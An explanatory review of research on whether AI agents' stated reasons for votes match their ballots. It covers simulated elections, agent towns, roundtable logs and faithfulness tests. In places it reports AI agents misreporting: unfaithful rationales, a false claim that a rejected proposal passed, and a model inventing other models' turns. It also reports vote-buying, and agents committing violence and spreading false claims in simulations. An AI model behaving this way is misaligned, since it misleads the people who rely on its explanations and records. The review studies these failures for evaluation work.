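Counting the topics in a large set of rationales shows what a model tends to write about when it explains a vote. If the prompts are identical, the counts can also show differences between models, as they do for tax in PoliticalSim. Counting topics is much less useful for finding out what decided the votes.

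A theme can appear in every rationale without explaining why voters chose one leading candidate over another. In AgentElect's sample election, all four voters credit both Julia and Kate with sustainability and fairness. Both themes would appear in 100% of rationales, but neither can explain why three voters chose Julia and one chose Kate. A count of "redistribution" has a similar problem if it combines voters who want more of it with voters who want less.

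In PoliticalSim's simulated parliament, legislators could cite a reason often but rarely act on it. In all four models, more than 60% of the legislators cited their constituency's interests, local industries or jobs when they explained their votes on bills. But when a Qwen legislator's own estimate of those interests conflicted with the party line, it voted for its constituency only 6% of the time. Lobbyists had much more influence on Qwen's legislators, who backed about 90% of bills after a briefing from a group that stood to gain and about 30% after one from a group that stood to lose.

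Their explanations may still have been sincere. The lobbyists' briefings included a figure for the bill's effect on the legislator's district, and Onami and colleagues found that the groups skewed it in their own favor. A legislator who believed the figure could honestly say that it was voting for its district. The count would include that explanation under "constituency interests" without showing that the figure came from a lobbyist.

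Counts can also reflect details that the researchers wrote into the prompt. *Improving Language Model Personas via Rationalization with Psychological Scaffolds* (2025) describes a related task in which a model writes reasons for an opinion that a person has already given. One profile describes a divorced woman over 65 who feels no pressure from her family to marry her partner. The model explained that her family understands her because she has been through a divorce, but the profile gives no such reason. The model took "divorced" from a list of facts and used it to explain an answer it already had.

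Models differ in how often their reasoning mentions the backgrounds described in their prompts. In *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025), models predicted harmful side effects of drugs from prompts that described people with different social backgrounds. ChatGPT-4o mentioned those backgrounds in its reasoning more often than Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, which generally did so in fewer than 15% of cases. The backgrounds could have influenced ChatGPT-4o more, or it could just tend to mention them more. Finding out which requires changing the background and checking whether the answer changes.

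Repetition also makes the reasons hard to count, because a hundred rationales from one model aren't a hundred separate opinions. In the discussion about Julia's quota, Noah and Olivia repeat most of Luke's statement word for word. We would count three agents worried about "economic viability", though Noah and Olivia may only have been continuing the text they were given.

The count also depends on who sorts the explanations into topics, and Onami and colleagues don't say how they did this. Faulkner and colleagues checked a similar step for the leaders' speeches, but not for the vote rationales. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the speeches and compared its labels with those of three other models on 880 statements. Agreement was high, at 0.85 for cooperative language on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels are therefore reproducible, although the four models could share the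 same mistakes.

Political scientists have faced this problem with human voters. Some asked people what might make them vote for or against a candidate, then used the answers to explain their preferences. *Rationalization and Derivation Processes in Survey Studies of Political Candidate Evaluation* (Rahn et al., 1994) examined whether people build a preference from such reasons or find the reasons afterwards to justify a preference they already have. Either process could produce the same list of reasons, so counting the reasons may not distinguish between them.

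## What happened when AI agents organised their own votes?

In the elections described so far, researchers chose the voting rule and designed the ballot. Agents in two long-running projects had more freedom. One group had to arrange an election itself, and the other voted on proposals its own members wrote. People have also published logs of models choosing an AI leader. All of these contain unscripted behavior, but most come from a single run with no comparison group.

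### The AI Village election

In the AI Village, models from several companies work together and talk in a group chat. On day 279 the organizers told them to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. According to AI Digest, several Claude and Gemini models proposed platforms and voting procedures, and GPT-5 drew up a timetable with a Google Form as the ballot, but nobody published the form. The agents waited past their 10:35 deadline, and at 11:25 they switched to approval voting in the chat.

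DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received nine approvals each. DeepSeek then won a runoff by seven votes to one, with none for the third candidate, and chose to have the group build an interactive fiction game.

The tie probably reflects how freely the agents gave their approval. If ten of them voted, they cast 27 of a possible 30 approvals for these three candidates, so at least seven voters approved all three. The runoff made each voter pick one, and most picked DeepSeek. They may have preferred it all along, but if they voted in the chat again, later voters could also have followed earlier ones.

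AI Digest reports the vote totals but not the voters' reasons, so it is unclear whether DeepSeek's platform had anything to do with its victory. The totals may also be unreliable, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the summary and the same model was one of the agents in the village. The summary carries a warning that it might contain inaccuracies.

The agents also had to interpret their own rules. The next day, the banner still carried the instruction to elect a leader, and GPT-5.1 avoided a second election by ruling that DeepSeek's term lasted a week. On day 283 the agents voted again anyway. DeepSeek won 9–0, with its opponent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also voting for it.

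### A town that almost always voted yes

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe five simulated towns built by the company Emergence AI. Each town had ten agents and ran for up to 15 days. Four towns used a single model each (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four. Any agent could submit a proposal at the town hall to, for example, amend the constitution, create a new tool or remove an agent. If the proposal passed, an administrator program carried it out.

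The Claude town became known for its 98% approval rate, which is the share of individual votes in favor, not the share of proposals that passed. The agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, so about 325 were in favor and about seven were against. Fortune (2026) reported 332 votes "in favor of" the 58 proposals, but 332 is the total number of votes cast.

The share of proposals that passed must have been lower. A proposal needed the support of seven of the ten agents, and the program counted the proposer's support automatically, so each proposal needed six more votes. If that rule held throughout, 325 favorable votes could have passed at most 54 of the 58 proposals, or 93%.

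The 98% also leaves out agents that didn't vote. A proposal passed automatically on its sixth favorable vote, and the average proposal received 5.7 votes, so three or four agents typically didn't vote. Some of them may have objected. But the early cutoff can't explain the near-unanimity by itself, because if a third of the agents had opposed a typical proposal and voted in random order, there would have been far more than seven votes against.

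The agents' prompt told them to weigh each proposal and "not simply vote 'for' everything", and the constitution required independent judgment. One agent, Anchor, was assigned to provoke conflict whenever the others agreed too easily. On the first day, the town still adopted a tax on inactivity, a rule that public research claims must be testable, and a system of reputation scores.

Several explanations are possible. The agents could comment on proposals and revise them, so they may have settled some disagreements before voting. They also had an incentive to stay on good terms, because getting a proposal accepted restored an agent's "influence", one of the needs it had to maintain. The voters were also copies of the model that had written the proposals, so they may have been inclined to like its ideas. Sharing a model can't be the full explanation, though, because the Gemini town also ran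 on a single model and its approval rate was between 55% and 85%.

Akkil and colleagues class any approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping, but they think the number of votes in the Claude town suggests active engagement. Emergence AI's own report, *EMERGENCE WORLD*, is more critical and describes meaningful dissent as largely absent. The company also says the Claude town voted most, while Akkil and colleagues say the mixed town did, and they put approval there near 55%.

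Neither account can settle why the Claude agents voted yes, partly because the voting tool recorded a proposal number and a vote but had no field for a reason. An agent could explain itself in a comment, a conversation or its diary, but it didn't have to.

### Mira's vote for its own removal

In the best-known ballot from these towns, an agent called Mira in the mixed town cast the deciding vote to remove itself. Mira did explain this vote in its diary, calling it "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

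Mira and its ally Flora both ran on Gemini 3 Flash. Akkil and colleagues counted 237 assaults, thefts and arson attacks in the town, of which Mira committed 102 and Flora 114, so the other agents had reason to want them gone. Huxiu's *让5个AI文明自己活15天，Claude建成了乌托邦，Grok四天团灭。* (2026), a Chinese blogger's retelling, adds that the two had labeled each other romantic partners and that the remaining agents drafted an act to remove them both. It places Mira's vote after the relationship had begun to break down, which fits the company's shorter account.

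The diary entry is consistent with Mira's vote but too vague to explain much. "Coherence" could refer to the town, to Mira's character or to the story Mira had been telling about itself. The entry also doesn't show whether the vote came from a concern for coherence or from something else, such as the quarrel with Flora, the other agents' arguments or Mira's assigned role, which involved running social experiments and publishing the results.

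Nobody told Mira to vote this way, but the designers had made it possible. They built a procedure for removing agents, let agents vote on their own cases and gave them diaries. Mira's vote was "deciding" only because it completed the required majority, and every other vote for removal also counted towards that majority.

Emergence AI ran each kind of town several times and found that the general pattern held, but its figures come from one representative run of each. The company presents Mira's vote as an example of what can happen and makes no causal claim about the model. One vote can't show whether Gemini agents tend to accept their own removal, or whether Mira would vote the same way again from the same starting point.

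### Bargains and false information

Agents in these towns also offered one another credits or favors for votes. To confirm that a vote had been bought, Akkil and colleagues checked the records for an explicit offer, a payment and a vote by the recipient for the buyer's proposal.

The researchers found about 25 offers to buy votes in the Grok town, but they list only two completed deals across all five towns. In one, Flora and Genome of the Grok town each voted for the other's proposal as promised, without any payment. The other is doubtful, because an agent in the mixed town received credits for its vote but returned them and announced that it was "not for sale". An offer to buy a vote was therefore poor evidence of how the other agent would vote.

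Some agents also made false statements about results. One agent in the mixed town voted on a proposal that the town rejected, then announced 37 hours after the rejection that the proposal had passed.

False information can also affect the vote itself. In a later experiment, Emergence World 2, agents accepted other agents' false claims without checking them and voted to "kill" one of the group, according to Wallstreetcn's *研究显示AI智能体在模拟实验中撒谎、偷窃，投票“杀死”同类*, a brief based on Bloomberg's reporting. These voters could have been sincere about their reasons, like the PoliticalSim legislators who relied on skewed briefings.

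### Choosing an AI leader

Public logs of models electing an AI leader contain more explicit reasons. In *AI Roundtable Debate*, which the company Opper publishes online, models vote, read one another's arguments and vote again. These logs are only illustrations, because a reader can't tell how often the same question would produce a different result.

In one session, four models were asked to elect a leader and told that they should all agree by the final round. The options were Claude, Grok, Gemini and OpenAI. Claude led the first round with two votes and won the second with three.

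GPT-5.4 first voted for OpenAI, its own maker, and then switched to Claude. It openly gave a strategic reason for switching, which was that Claude was already ahead and the aim was to agree. Gemini 3.1 Pro voted for Claude in both rounds. It cited Claude's lead and also said that being first on the list made Claude a natural Schelling point (an option people choose because they expect others to choose it). The effect of list order usually has to be inferred from many ballots, but here a voter gave it as a reason.

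Grok 4.1 Fast kept voting for Grok. It praised its own truthfulness and wit, dismissed list order as arbitrary and asked the others to join it for the sake of unity. Nobody else had voted for Grok, so this was the least likely way to reach agreement.

Claude Opus 4.6 also voted for its own side, but its explanation contradicted its vote. It argued that Claude was a neutral choice because "it's not self-voting (unlike Grok)", although earlier in the same reply it had counted itself as one of Claude's two supporters. The model may have treated "Claude" as just another name on the list, or it may have repeated a persuasive point without checking it. This single reply shows that a model can misdescribe its own ballot, but not how often that happens.

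In another session of Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, six models voted on who should lead an "AI Council". They weren't asked to agree, but Claude's support rose from five votes to six. Claude was second on the list this time, so being listed first can't explain the result.

Claude Opus 4 voted for Claude and acknowledged its "obvious bias in voting for myself", but argued that the other models' support showed the choice was more than self-promotion. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 backed Claude over their own makers' models, citing its commitment to safety and its willingness to admit uncertainty. Both also mentioned the consensus.

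GPT-5.4 again started with ChatGPT, its own maker's product, and again switched to the front-runner. This time its explanation was that the arguments had persuaded it that a council leader needed careful judgment more than broad usefulness. The explanation didn't mention that GPT-5.4 had been outvoted five to one. The arguments may have changed its vote, but being outvoted could also have caused the switch, as the polls seem to have done in PoliticalSim.

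In explaining its vote, Sonar Pro, which cited web sources, noted that earlier AI Roundtables had endorsed Claude for roles such as president. It used models' published votes as an argument for voting the same way, which makes these sessions harder to treat as separate evidence.

A voter can also join a majority while saying it prefers something else. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Debate*, an elimination vote had to be unanimous to save an imaginary world. Kimi K3 switched its vote from Deepseek V4 to Fable, but said that only its tactics had changed and that its original case "still stands on substance".

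### A private vote without reasons

Oddbit's *Game cd4d76b0*, a hobbyist's log, records a long discussion but no reasons for the votes. Five models talked for five rounds and then voted privately on which one would "survive". Claude 3 Opus won with votes from GPT-5.1, Qwen3-Max and MiniMax-M2. Kimi K2 Thinking voted for itself, and Claude 3 Opus voted for Kimi.

MiniMax had said in each of its last three turns that it couldn't take part in a vote to shut down other models, but it still cast a ballot. The instructions let each model vote for itself or another model and didn't mention abstaining, so the ballot may show only that MiniMax answered the question it received.

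Three models also credited MiniMax with work that Claude 3 Opus had written, which could have affected the result. The models had agreed to write specifications for a system that removes misinformation. In the second round, Claude 3 Opus wrote its own and then invented turns for the other four models. One of these, under MiniMax's name, contained formulas for estimating risk. MiniMax never wrote a specification, but GPT-5.1, Kimi and Qwen later praised it for those formulas.

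GPT-5.1's vote also seems to conflict with its stated criteria. It repeatedly named respect for length limits as one of its main criteria, but then voted for Claude 3 Opus, whose second turn went far beyond the limit of three short paragraphs. GPT-5.1 may have attributed most of that text to the other models. It had also praised Claude for making a difficult problem clear to ordinary readers, and may have given more weight to that. GPT-5.1 had broken the length limit itself, so perhaps the criterion never influenced its vote much.

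## How can a rationale be tested against a vote?

A rationale can match a vote in three ways. Ballot agreement means that the rationale supports the candidate the voter chose. Valid derivation means that the voter's stated reasons imply that choice. Causal faithfulness means that the stated reasons caused the vote. Each is harder to test than the one before. Testing agreement requires only the rationale and the ballot, testing derivation requires reasons precise enough to show which choice they imply, and testing causal faithfulness requires more votes under changed conditions. Most of the methods come from other tasks, such as exam questions, medical advice and poker.

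Suppose a voter gives the economy a weight of 0.5, the environment 0.3 and security 0.2. It scores three candidates out of 10 on each issue, and the weighted totals follow:

| Candidate | Economy | Environment | Security | Weighted total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 6 | 4 | 9 | 6.0 |
| B | 8 | 5 | 3 | 6.1 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 6 | 6.4 |

The voter chooses B "because the economy matters most".

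### Ballot agreement

This vote passes the agreement test because the rationale supports B, who has the best economic score, and the ballot names B. Passing rules out some simple failures, such as a voter that argues for one candidate and names another, or a program that records the wrong name. It doesn't show that the reasons were good or that they affected the vote. A model that votes before writing its reasons, for example, passes almost automatically.

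Agreement across a whole electorate can also look better than it is when one candidate dominates. Suppose 1,000 voters choose between Julia and Kate, and 95% of the rationales and 95% of the ballots favor Julia. If someone shuffled the rationales and handed them back to the voters at random, 90.5% would still match the ballots:

0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement, p(o), exceeds the agreement expected by chance, p(e):

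κ = (p(o) − p(e)) / (1 − p(e))

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If 94% of the rationales match the ballots, it is 0.035/0.095, or about 0.37. The counts behind that figure are:

| | Ballot for Julia | Ballot for Kate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale for Julia | 920 | 30 |
| Rationale for Kate | 30 | 20 |

Only 20 of the 50 voters who argued for Kate voted for her, which is easy to miss behind a figure of 94%.

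Kappa becomes unstable when nearly all the answers fall into one category. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) reports a kappa of −0.11 for one set of ratings even though the raters gave the same score 78.6% of the time. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), kappa was zero for some tasks because one annotator gave every item the same label.

Researchers sometimes use other measures for this reason. *RupeeBias* (2026) uses a version of kappa that ignores how common each category is. With two categories it is 2p(o) − 1, which gives 0.88 for Julia and Kate. Gwet's AC1, which *Move Fast and Mend Things* reports alongside kappa, gives about 0.93. These measures are useful for checking whether two people label texts reliably, where agreeing on the common label is an achievement. They are less useful here, because matches on Julia raise the score so much that the contradictory votes for Kate barely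 lower it. It's best to publish all four counts, so that readers can see where the mismatches are.

If every voter argues for and votes for the same candidate, kappa is undefined because its formula gives zero divided by zero. Every rationale matches its ballot, but no voter argued for the other candidate, so nobody can tell whether a voter that did would also have voted for her.

### Coding the rationales

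Before counting matches, someone has to code each rationale, which means deciding which candidate it supports and what reasons it gives. Coding errors can look like mistakes by the voters. Even if every rationale in the Julia and Kate election matched its ballot, a coder that misread 3% of the 950 rationales for Julia as support for Kate would create nearly 30 false contradictions, about as many as the table shows in that cell.

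Human coders can follow a concession or a sarcastic remark, but they are slow and don't always agree. *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025) built simulations of civic meetings from real recordings and asked workers whether pairs of remarks came from the same speaker. Two workers agreed 83.8% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.263 because 80.3% of all answers were "Yes". Coders who can see the ballot may also read an unclear rationale as supporting it, so researchers should hide the ballot from them.

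The voter can end its rationale with a fixed tag, such as "SUPPORTS: B", which a program compares with the ballot. This avoids most of the need to interpret the prose. In a poker experiment in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (Wang, 2026), reading an explicit tag instead of searching the prose cut one model's measured mismatch from 26.4% to 0.7%. However, the model also writes the tag, so it could write "SUPPORTS: B" to fit its ballot after a paragraph that leans towards C.

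Researchers can also search existing rationales for fixed word patterns. This takes few resources and gives the same result every time, but it finds only wording the researchers expected and can't distinguish a reason from a passing mention.

A language model can classify thousands of rationales and handle unexpected wording, but the results depend heavily on which model is used and how it interprets the task. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, used three methods to measure how many of 10,276 reasoning traces acknowledged a planted hint that had changed a model's answer to a test question. Word patterns alone put the share at 74.4%, patterns backed by a panel of three models put it at 82.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4 put it at 69.7%.

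The gap was widest for hints that appealed to someone's opinion, where the panel method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. In a typical case, the model notes in its trace that a professor suggested answer B, then works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The patterns count this as acknowledging the hint. Sonnet doesn't, because the trace presents the opinion as incidental. The same problem would arise in an election if a voter wrote, "Kate leads the poll. Having compared the plans, I also prefer Kate." Researchers need to decide in advance whether that counts as citing the poll.

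Young had no human labels, so the comparison can't show which method was most accurate. But the choice of method affected the rankings. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of 12 for acknowledging hints under the panel method and seventh under Sonnet. Models can still disagree when given the same instructions. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three models labeled medical answers using identical prompts, and their average agreement (kappa) was 0.118.

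A reasonable compromise is to have people code a sample and a model code the rest. *NomicLaw* (Hota and Jokinen, 2025), one of the few studies to code the reasons AI agents give for their votes, took this approach. Its agents propose legal rules, argue for them, vote on one and briefly explain the vote. Two models sorted 2,200 proposals and justifications by legal theme, and people checked 10% of the labels, with a kappa of at least 0.7. This supports the labels, but a theme such as fairness doesn't identify the proposal a voter prefers, so testing whether an explanation matches a ballot would need a separate code for the preferred proposal.

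Tone is even less informative, because a positive rationale could support any of the candidates. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) scores how positive AI voters' rationales sound but does not claim that tone caused the votes.

### Derivation

The vote for B fails the derivation test, because the voter's own weights and scores give C a higher total. The economy does matter most to this voter, but B's 1.5-point lead on it is smaller than C's combined 1.8-point lead on the environment and security.

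A reader who saw only "because the economy matters most" could not have found this error. That explanation also fits a different rule, choosing the best candidate on the most important issue, which does select B. A strict test therefore requires the voter to state how it combines its reasons, preferably before it votes. If it states them afterward, it could choose weights that justify the candidate it has already named. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, guard against this by asking models for their weights and their choices in separate sessions, so that a model can't infer its weights from its earlier choices.

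One of Wang's poker agents made a decision that did not follow from its own reasoning. It estimated its chance of winning at 42% and calculated that it needed only 16.7% to justify staying in. It restated the rule it had been given, which was to raise if its estimated chance exceeded the required chance by more than five percentage points. It then matched the bet instead of raising, citing the hand's "marginal strength". Its action agreed with the decision it had announced, but the decision broke the rule.

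Some failures are too narrow to be strong evidence that the rationale doesn't match the vote. If the weight on the economy rose from 0.5 to 0.55 and the other two shrank in proportion, B would beat C by 6.29 to 6.26, so the voter may just have rounded its weights. Wang puts such borderline cases in a separate category, and an election audit could do the same by reporting the margin with each failure.

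A voter may also have a tactical reason to vote for someone other than its top-scoring candidate. If it scores C highest but says that C has no chance of winning and that it prefers B to A, its reasons do imply a vote for B. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) works out in advance which ballots would improve the result for the voter. This makes such claims easier to check, and successful tactics can then be separated from attempts that don't help.

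A valid derivation can start from false information. If B's economic plan would never work, a score of 8 is a mistake, but the arithmetic that follows may be sound.

Many rationales give no weights or rules, so coders can look only for clear contradictions. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026) uses this approach for agents that negotiate repeatedly. A model acting as an assessor finds the share of an agent's votes that contradict its public rationales and known priorities. An agent with fewer than three relevant votes gets a score of 0.5 to mark the lack of evidence. Different assessors may reach different verdicts on the same vote, and finding no contradiction doesn't prove good faith. Any such measure also favors vague rationales, because they offer little to contradict.

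### Causal faithfulness

Testing what caused a vote requires an experiment. In a counterfactual test, researchers change one factor in the prompt, keep the rest the same, collect new votes and compare them with what the rationale implies.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, define a test of whether a model's reasoning is faithful. They change the factors in the prompt that the model described as decisive, then ask again. The reasoning is faithful if it explains the difference between the old answer and the new one. A rationale can fail this test by citing a reason that had no effect on the vote.

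A rationale can also fail by leaving out something that affected the vote. *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023) introduced a test that edits the input until the answer changes, then checks whether the new explanation reflects the edit. If it doesn't, the explanation is unfaithful.

The vote for B needs both kinds of test. The researchers first weaken B's economic plan until the voter scores it 5 instead of 8. They then restore the plan and change the order of the candidates, so that B is no longer listed first. Each version of the prompt goes to the model 100 times, in a new session each time. The results might be:

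| Prompt | Votes for B |
| --- | --- |
| Original | 80 |
| Original, repeated | 77 |
| Weaker economic plan for B | 30 |
| Different candidate order | 62 |

B lost 50 votes when the plan was weakened, so the economy mattered. B also lost 18 votes under the new order, although candidate order should make no difference and the rationale doesn't mention it. The stated reason was therefore real but incomplete. As this case shows, a rationale can also name a real cause even though its derivation is invalid. The economy may have counted for more than the stated weight of 0.5.

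Researchers have to decide how large a change must be to count as an effect. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collect 30 responses to each prompt in *Would this change your answer?* They treat a shift of at least 50 percentage points as an effect and a shift of 15 or less as no effect, and exclude anything in between. By that standard, the economy affected the vote for B, while the effect of the order is unresolved. In one of their real cases, Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 responses. After they renamed two misleading parameters, it made the error in 1 of 30.

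The overall shift in an electorate's votes doesn't show whether individual rationales are informative. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) addresses this by grouping decisions by stated reason and measuring how often the decisions in each group change. In an election, researchers could compare B's voters who cited the economy with those who cited security. If both groups abandoned B equally often when B's economic plan got worse, the rationales wouldn't reveal which voters cared about the economy.

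The model can also propose the change itself. In *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), a model rewrites the input so that it would make the opposite decision, and researchers then check whether the new input reverses its decision. They do this in a new session because the model might otherwise reverse its decision only to match the earlier request.

A stated reason may have mattered even if removing it doesn't change the vote. A voter may have two reasons for choosing B, either of which would be enough, so researchers would have to remove both at once to find the effect. The way they remove a reason also matters. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) either deletes the information about one attribute or sets it to "medium" for both options. If researchers delete B's economic plan from the prompt, the voter might guess what it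 was, whereas giving every candidate the same plan leaves less to guess.

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) questions whether these tests detect faithfulness or only self-consistency, since the process that produced the answer is usually unknown. The tests compare a model's text with its other outputs. Passing them shows that the rationale fits how the voter behaves when the prompt changes, but the model's internal computation could still differ from the one the rationale describes.

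### Repeats and paraphrases

The second run of the original prompt is there because votes can change by chance. Suppose the model has an 80% chance of choosing B, 15% of choosing C and 5% of choosing A each time. Two votes on the same prompt will then differ about a third of the time:

1 − (0.80² + 0.15² + 0.05²) = 0.335

A researcher who paired each original vote with a vote on an edited prompt could therefore count about 34 changes in 100 pairs even if the edit had no effect. Comparing totals is less noisy, but with 100 votes on each prompt, B's total could still differ by up to about 11 votes through ordinary chance. B lost 18 votes after the order changed, which is more than that.

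Rerunning the same prompt isn't enough of a baseline, because models also react to harmless changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on medical questions. It changed 14.9% of its answers when they changed the patient's gender and 14.1% when they paraphrased a sentence. In another experiment, 14 of 24 comparisons showed more change than reruns did, but only two of those 14 also showed more change than paraphrases did.

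The paraphrase should alter about as much text as the edit it is compared with. For one medical question, answers changed 6% of the time when paraphrases altered 5% of the text, and 14% of the time when they altered 60%. To test B's economic plan fairly, researchers would compare the weakened version with a paraphrase that changes about as many words but keeps the plan as strong as the original.

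This comparison is especially important at zero temperature, as in AgentElect. Repeated votes are then nearly identical, so a trivial rewording that changes the vote can look like a real effect. Counting changed votes can also miss an effect. If an edit lowers the probability of a vote for B from 95% to 85%, a program that always picks the most likely candidate records B both times. Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the probabilities directly, but some companies don't reveal them. Researchers can then repeat the vote many times at a higher temperature, though this tests the model under different settings from the election.

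A rationale should also help a reader predict how the voter would respond to a different ballot. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, have a second model act as the reader and predict the answer to a changed question, once with the original reasoning and once with only the original answer. Comparing the accuracy of the two sets of predictions shows whether the reasoning helped.

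These predictions, like ballot agreement, need a correction for lopsided results. In one set of tests, planted cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers about 16% of the time, so a reader that always predicted "no change" would be right about 84% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore multiply the share of influenced answers the reader detects by the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly identifies, and take the square root, so that always predicting "no change" scores zero.

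## Does the ballot agree with what the voter wrote?

The ballot usually agrees with the voter's written reasons, at least when both are in the same reply. The most direct evidence is a small audit of simulated Korean voters, in which 97 of 100 rationales supported the candidate who got the vote. Experiments on other tasks suggest that many apparent contradictions come from how researchers read the text or record the choice. They also suggest that a voter is more likely to make a decision that doesn't follow from its reasons than to cast a ballot that doesn't match its decision.

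### An audit of Korean voters

Researchers who simulate elections often collect rationales but rarely compare them with the ballots. Kang made this comparison in an appendix, using a simulation of South Korea's 2017 presidential election. The audit covers 200 rationales, 50 from each of four models. Half name Ahn Cheol-soo, a centrist who won 21.4% of the real vote but less than 2% in three of the four simulations. Claude Opus 4.7 read all the rationales and, for the 100 that name Ahn, judged whether the reasons supported the vote.

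The ballot agreed with what the voter wrote in all 25 cases for Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, in 24 for EXAONE-4.0-32B and in 23 for Llama-3.1-8B. In the three mismatches, the agent wrote more warmly about Ahn than about the candidate it chose, usually Moon Jae-in, who won the real election.

Because the sample has only 100 rationales, the true rate for texts like these could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. No human checked the coding, as Kang acknowledges, so the result shows that one language model found the other models' explanations consistent. The sample also leaves out most of the electorate, because it excludes every voter that didn't mention Ahn.

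Some of the omitted rationales would be the most interesting to check because they don't name the candidate the voter chose. DeepSeek's voters gave Ahn 9.2% of their votes, but only about 7.6% of them both voted for him and named him in the rationale, so roughly one in six of his DeepSeek voters didn't name him. Among EXAONE's voters who chose Yoo Seong-min, another minor candidate, about three in ten didn't name him. These rationales may describe the candidate without using his name, or they may argue for somebody else.

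The agents that praised Ahn but voted for Moon could also have had a tactical reason, such as thinking that Ahn couldn't win. An audit could check this with the method from *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, which uses everyone else's ballots to work out whether an insincere vote could have led to a winner the voter preferred. If no ballot could have helped, tactics can't justify the mismatch between the voter's stated preference and its vote.

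### Earlier statements and later votes

Agreement can be much weaker when the text comes from earlier in a discussion. Merrill and Srivastava simulated civic meetings and had GPT-5 judge whether each speaker's comments matched that speaker's later vote. On a scale from 0 to 1, consistency ranged from 0.31 for one version of Qwen-2.5-72B to 0.93 for one version of Llama-3.1-70B.

The Llama version labeled each remark with its purpose, such as proposing a motion, and the Qwen version did not. Adding these labels raised consistency in five of six comparisons, and raised the Qwen version's score from 0.31 to 0.67. But the simulations often ended without a vote, so the scores may be based on few ballots. GPT-5, the judge, agreed with the majority of human annotators only 71.4% of the time, so some of the apparent contradictions could be its mistakes.

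Some speakers may also have contradicted their early comments because those comments were no longer in their prompts. The program kept only the latest 1,024 tokens of the conversation, or several hundred words, so early comments could drop out before the vote. Others may have changed their positions after the discussion.

The legislators in PoliticalSim were far more consistent. Each one stated a position on a bill, read statements from eight colleagues and then voted. Onami and colleagues found that, among those that first supported or opposed the bill, 1.5% (Qwen3-14B) to 5.2% (gpt-oss-20b) voted differently after the debate. These figures don't depend on a judge, because the program recorded both choices. When each legislator voted, its prompt included its own opening statement.

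The debate may have persuaded some of the legislators that switched, so the rate of unexplained contradictions is probably lower still. But a low rate of switching isn't necessarily a sign of careful reasoning, since a legislator that just repeated the position in its prompt would also look consistent.

### Finding the decision in the text

In Kang's simulation, 10.6% of Qwen's voters mentioned Ahn, but only 7.4% of those voted for him. The rest discussed him and then argued for someone else. The audit found no mismatch in the 25 Qwen rationales it sampled. A program that treated any mention of Ahn as support would count more than nine in ten of the voters who mentioned him as contradicting themselves.

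Wang's poker experiment measures how large this kind of error can be. Three models each played 200 hands, and some of the agents reasoned in writing before they moved. To find each agent's decision, one program searched its prose for phrases such as "should raise" and took the last match. Another read a line on which the agent had to state its decision. Both programs then compared the decision with the agent's move:

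| Model | Mismatch, from prose | Mismatch, from decision line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26.4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | too few cases | 1.4% |

The search did badly because players discuss moves they don't make. An agent might write that raising is best but that it could also call (match the current bet), and the program might record "call". The program also found no decision in about half of Haiku's responses and a quarter of Flash-Lite's. AI voters who go through the candidates one by one also discuss candidates they don't choose, so a similar search could find false contradictions between their explanations and their ballots.

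The low figures in the last column show that agents nearly always made the move they had just announced. This is a fairly easy test, because the agent writes its decision immediately before its move and only has to repeat it. DeepSeek's figure covers only the 62% of its responses that included the decision line.

### Votes drawn separately from the text

A program can create a mismatch even if it reads the text perfectly. Suppose a voter would choose Julia 60% of the time and Kate 40% of the time. The program draws the voter's ballot at random with those odds, and in a separate session the voter picks a candidate with the same odds and explains the choice. The ballot and the explanation will then disagree 48% of the time:

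0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48

If a voter chooses Julia with probability p, and its ballot and explanation are sampled independently, the two disagree with probability 2p(1 − p). If the explanation always supports the voter's more likely choice, as it might at zero temperature, only the ballot varies, and the mismatch rate equals the probability of the less likely choice.

| Voter's split | Both drawn at random | Text always supports the favorite |
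| --- | --- | --- |
| 50–50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60–40 | 48% | 40% |
| 80–20 | 32% | 20% |
| 95–5 | 9.5% | 5% |

These disagreements arise not from errors of reasoning but because the voter is close to indifferent and the researcher has paired a ballot from one sampled response with an explanation from another.

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) reports how often this happens in a simulation of security monitoring. Agents decide whether to escalate or dismiss an alert, and each reply contains an answer and a one-sentence reason. The program draws the agent's action from the probabilities the model gave to the two options, rather than using the written answer.

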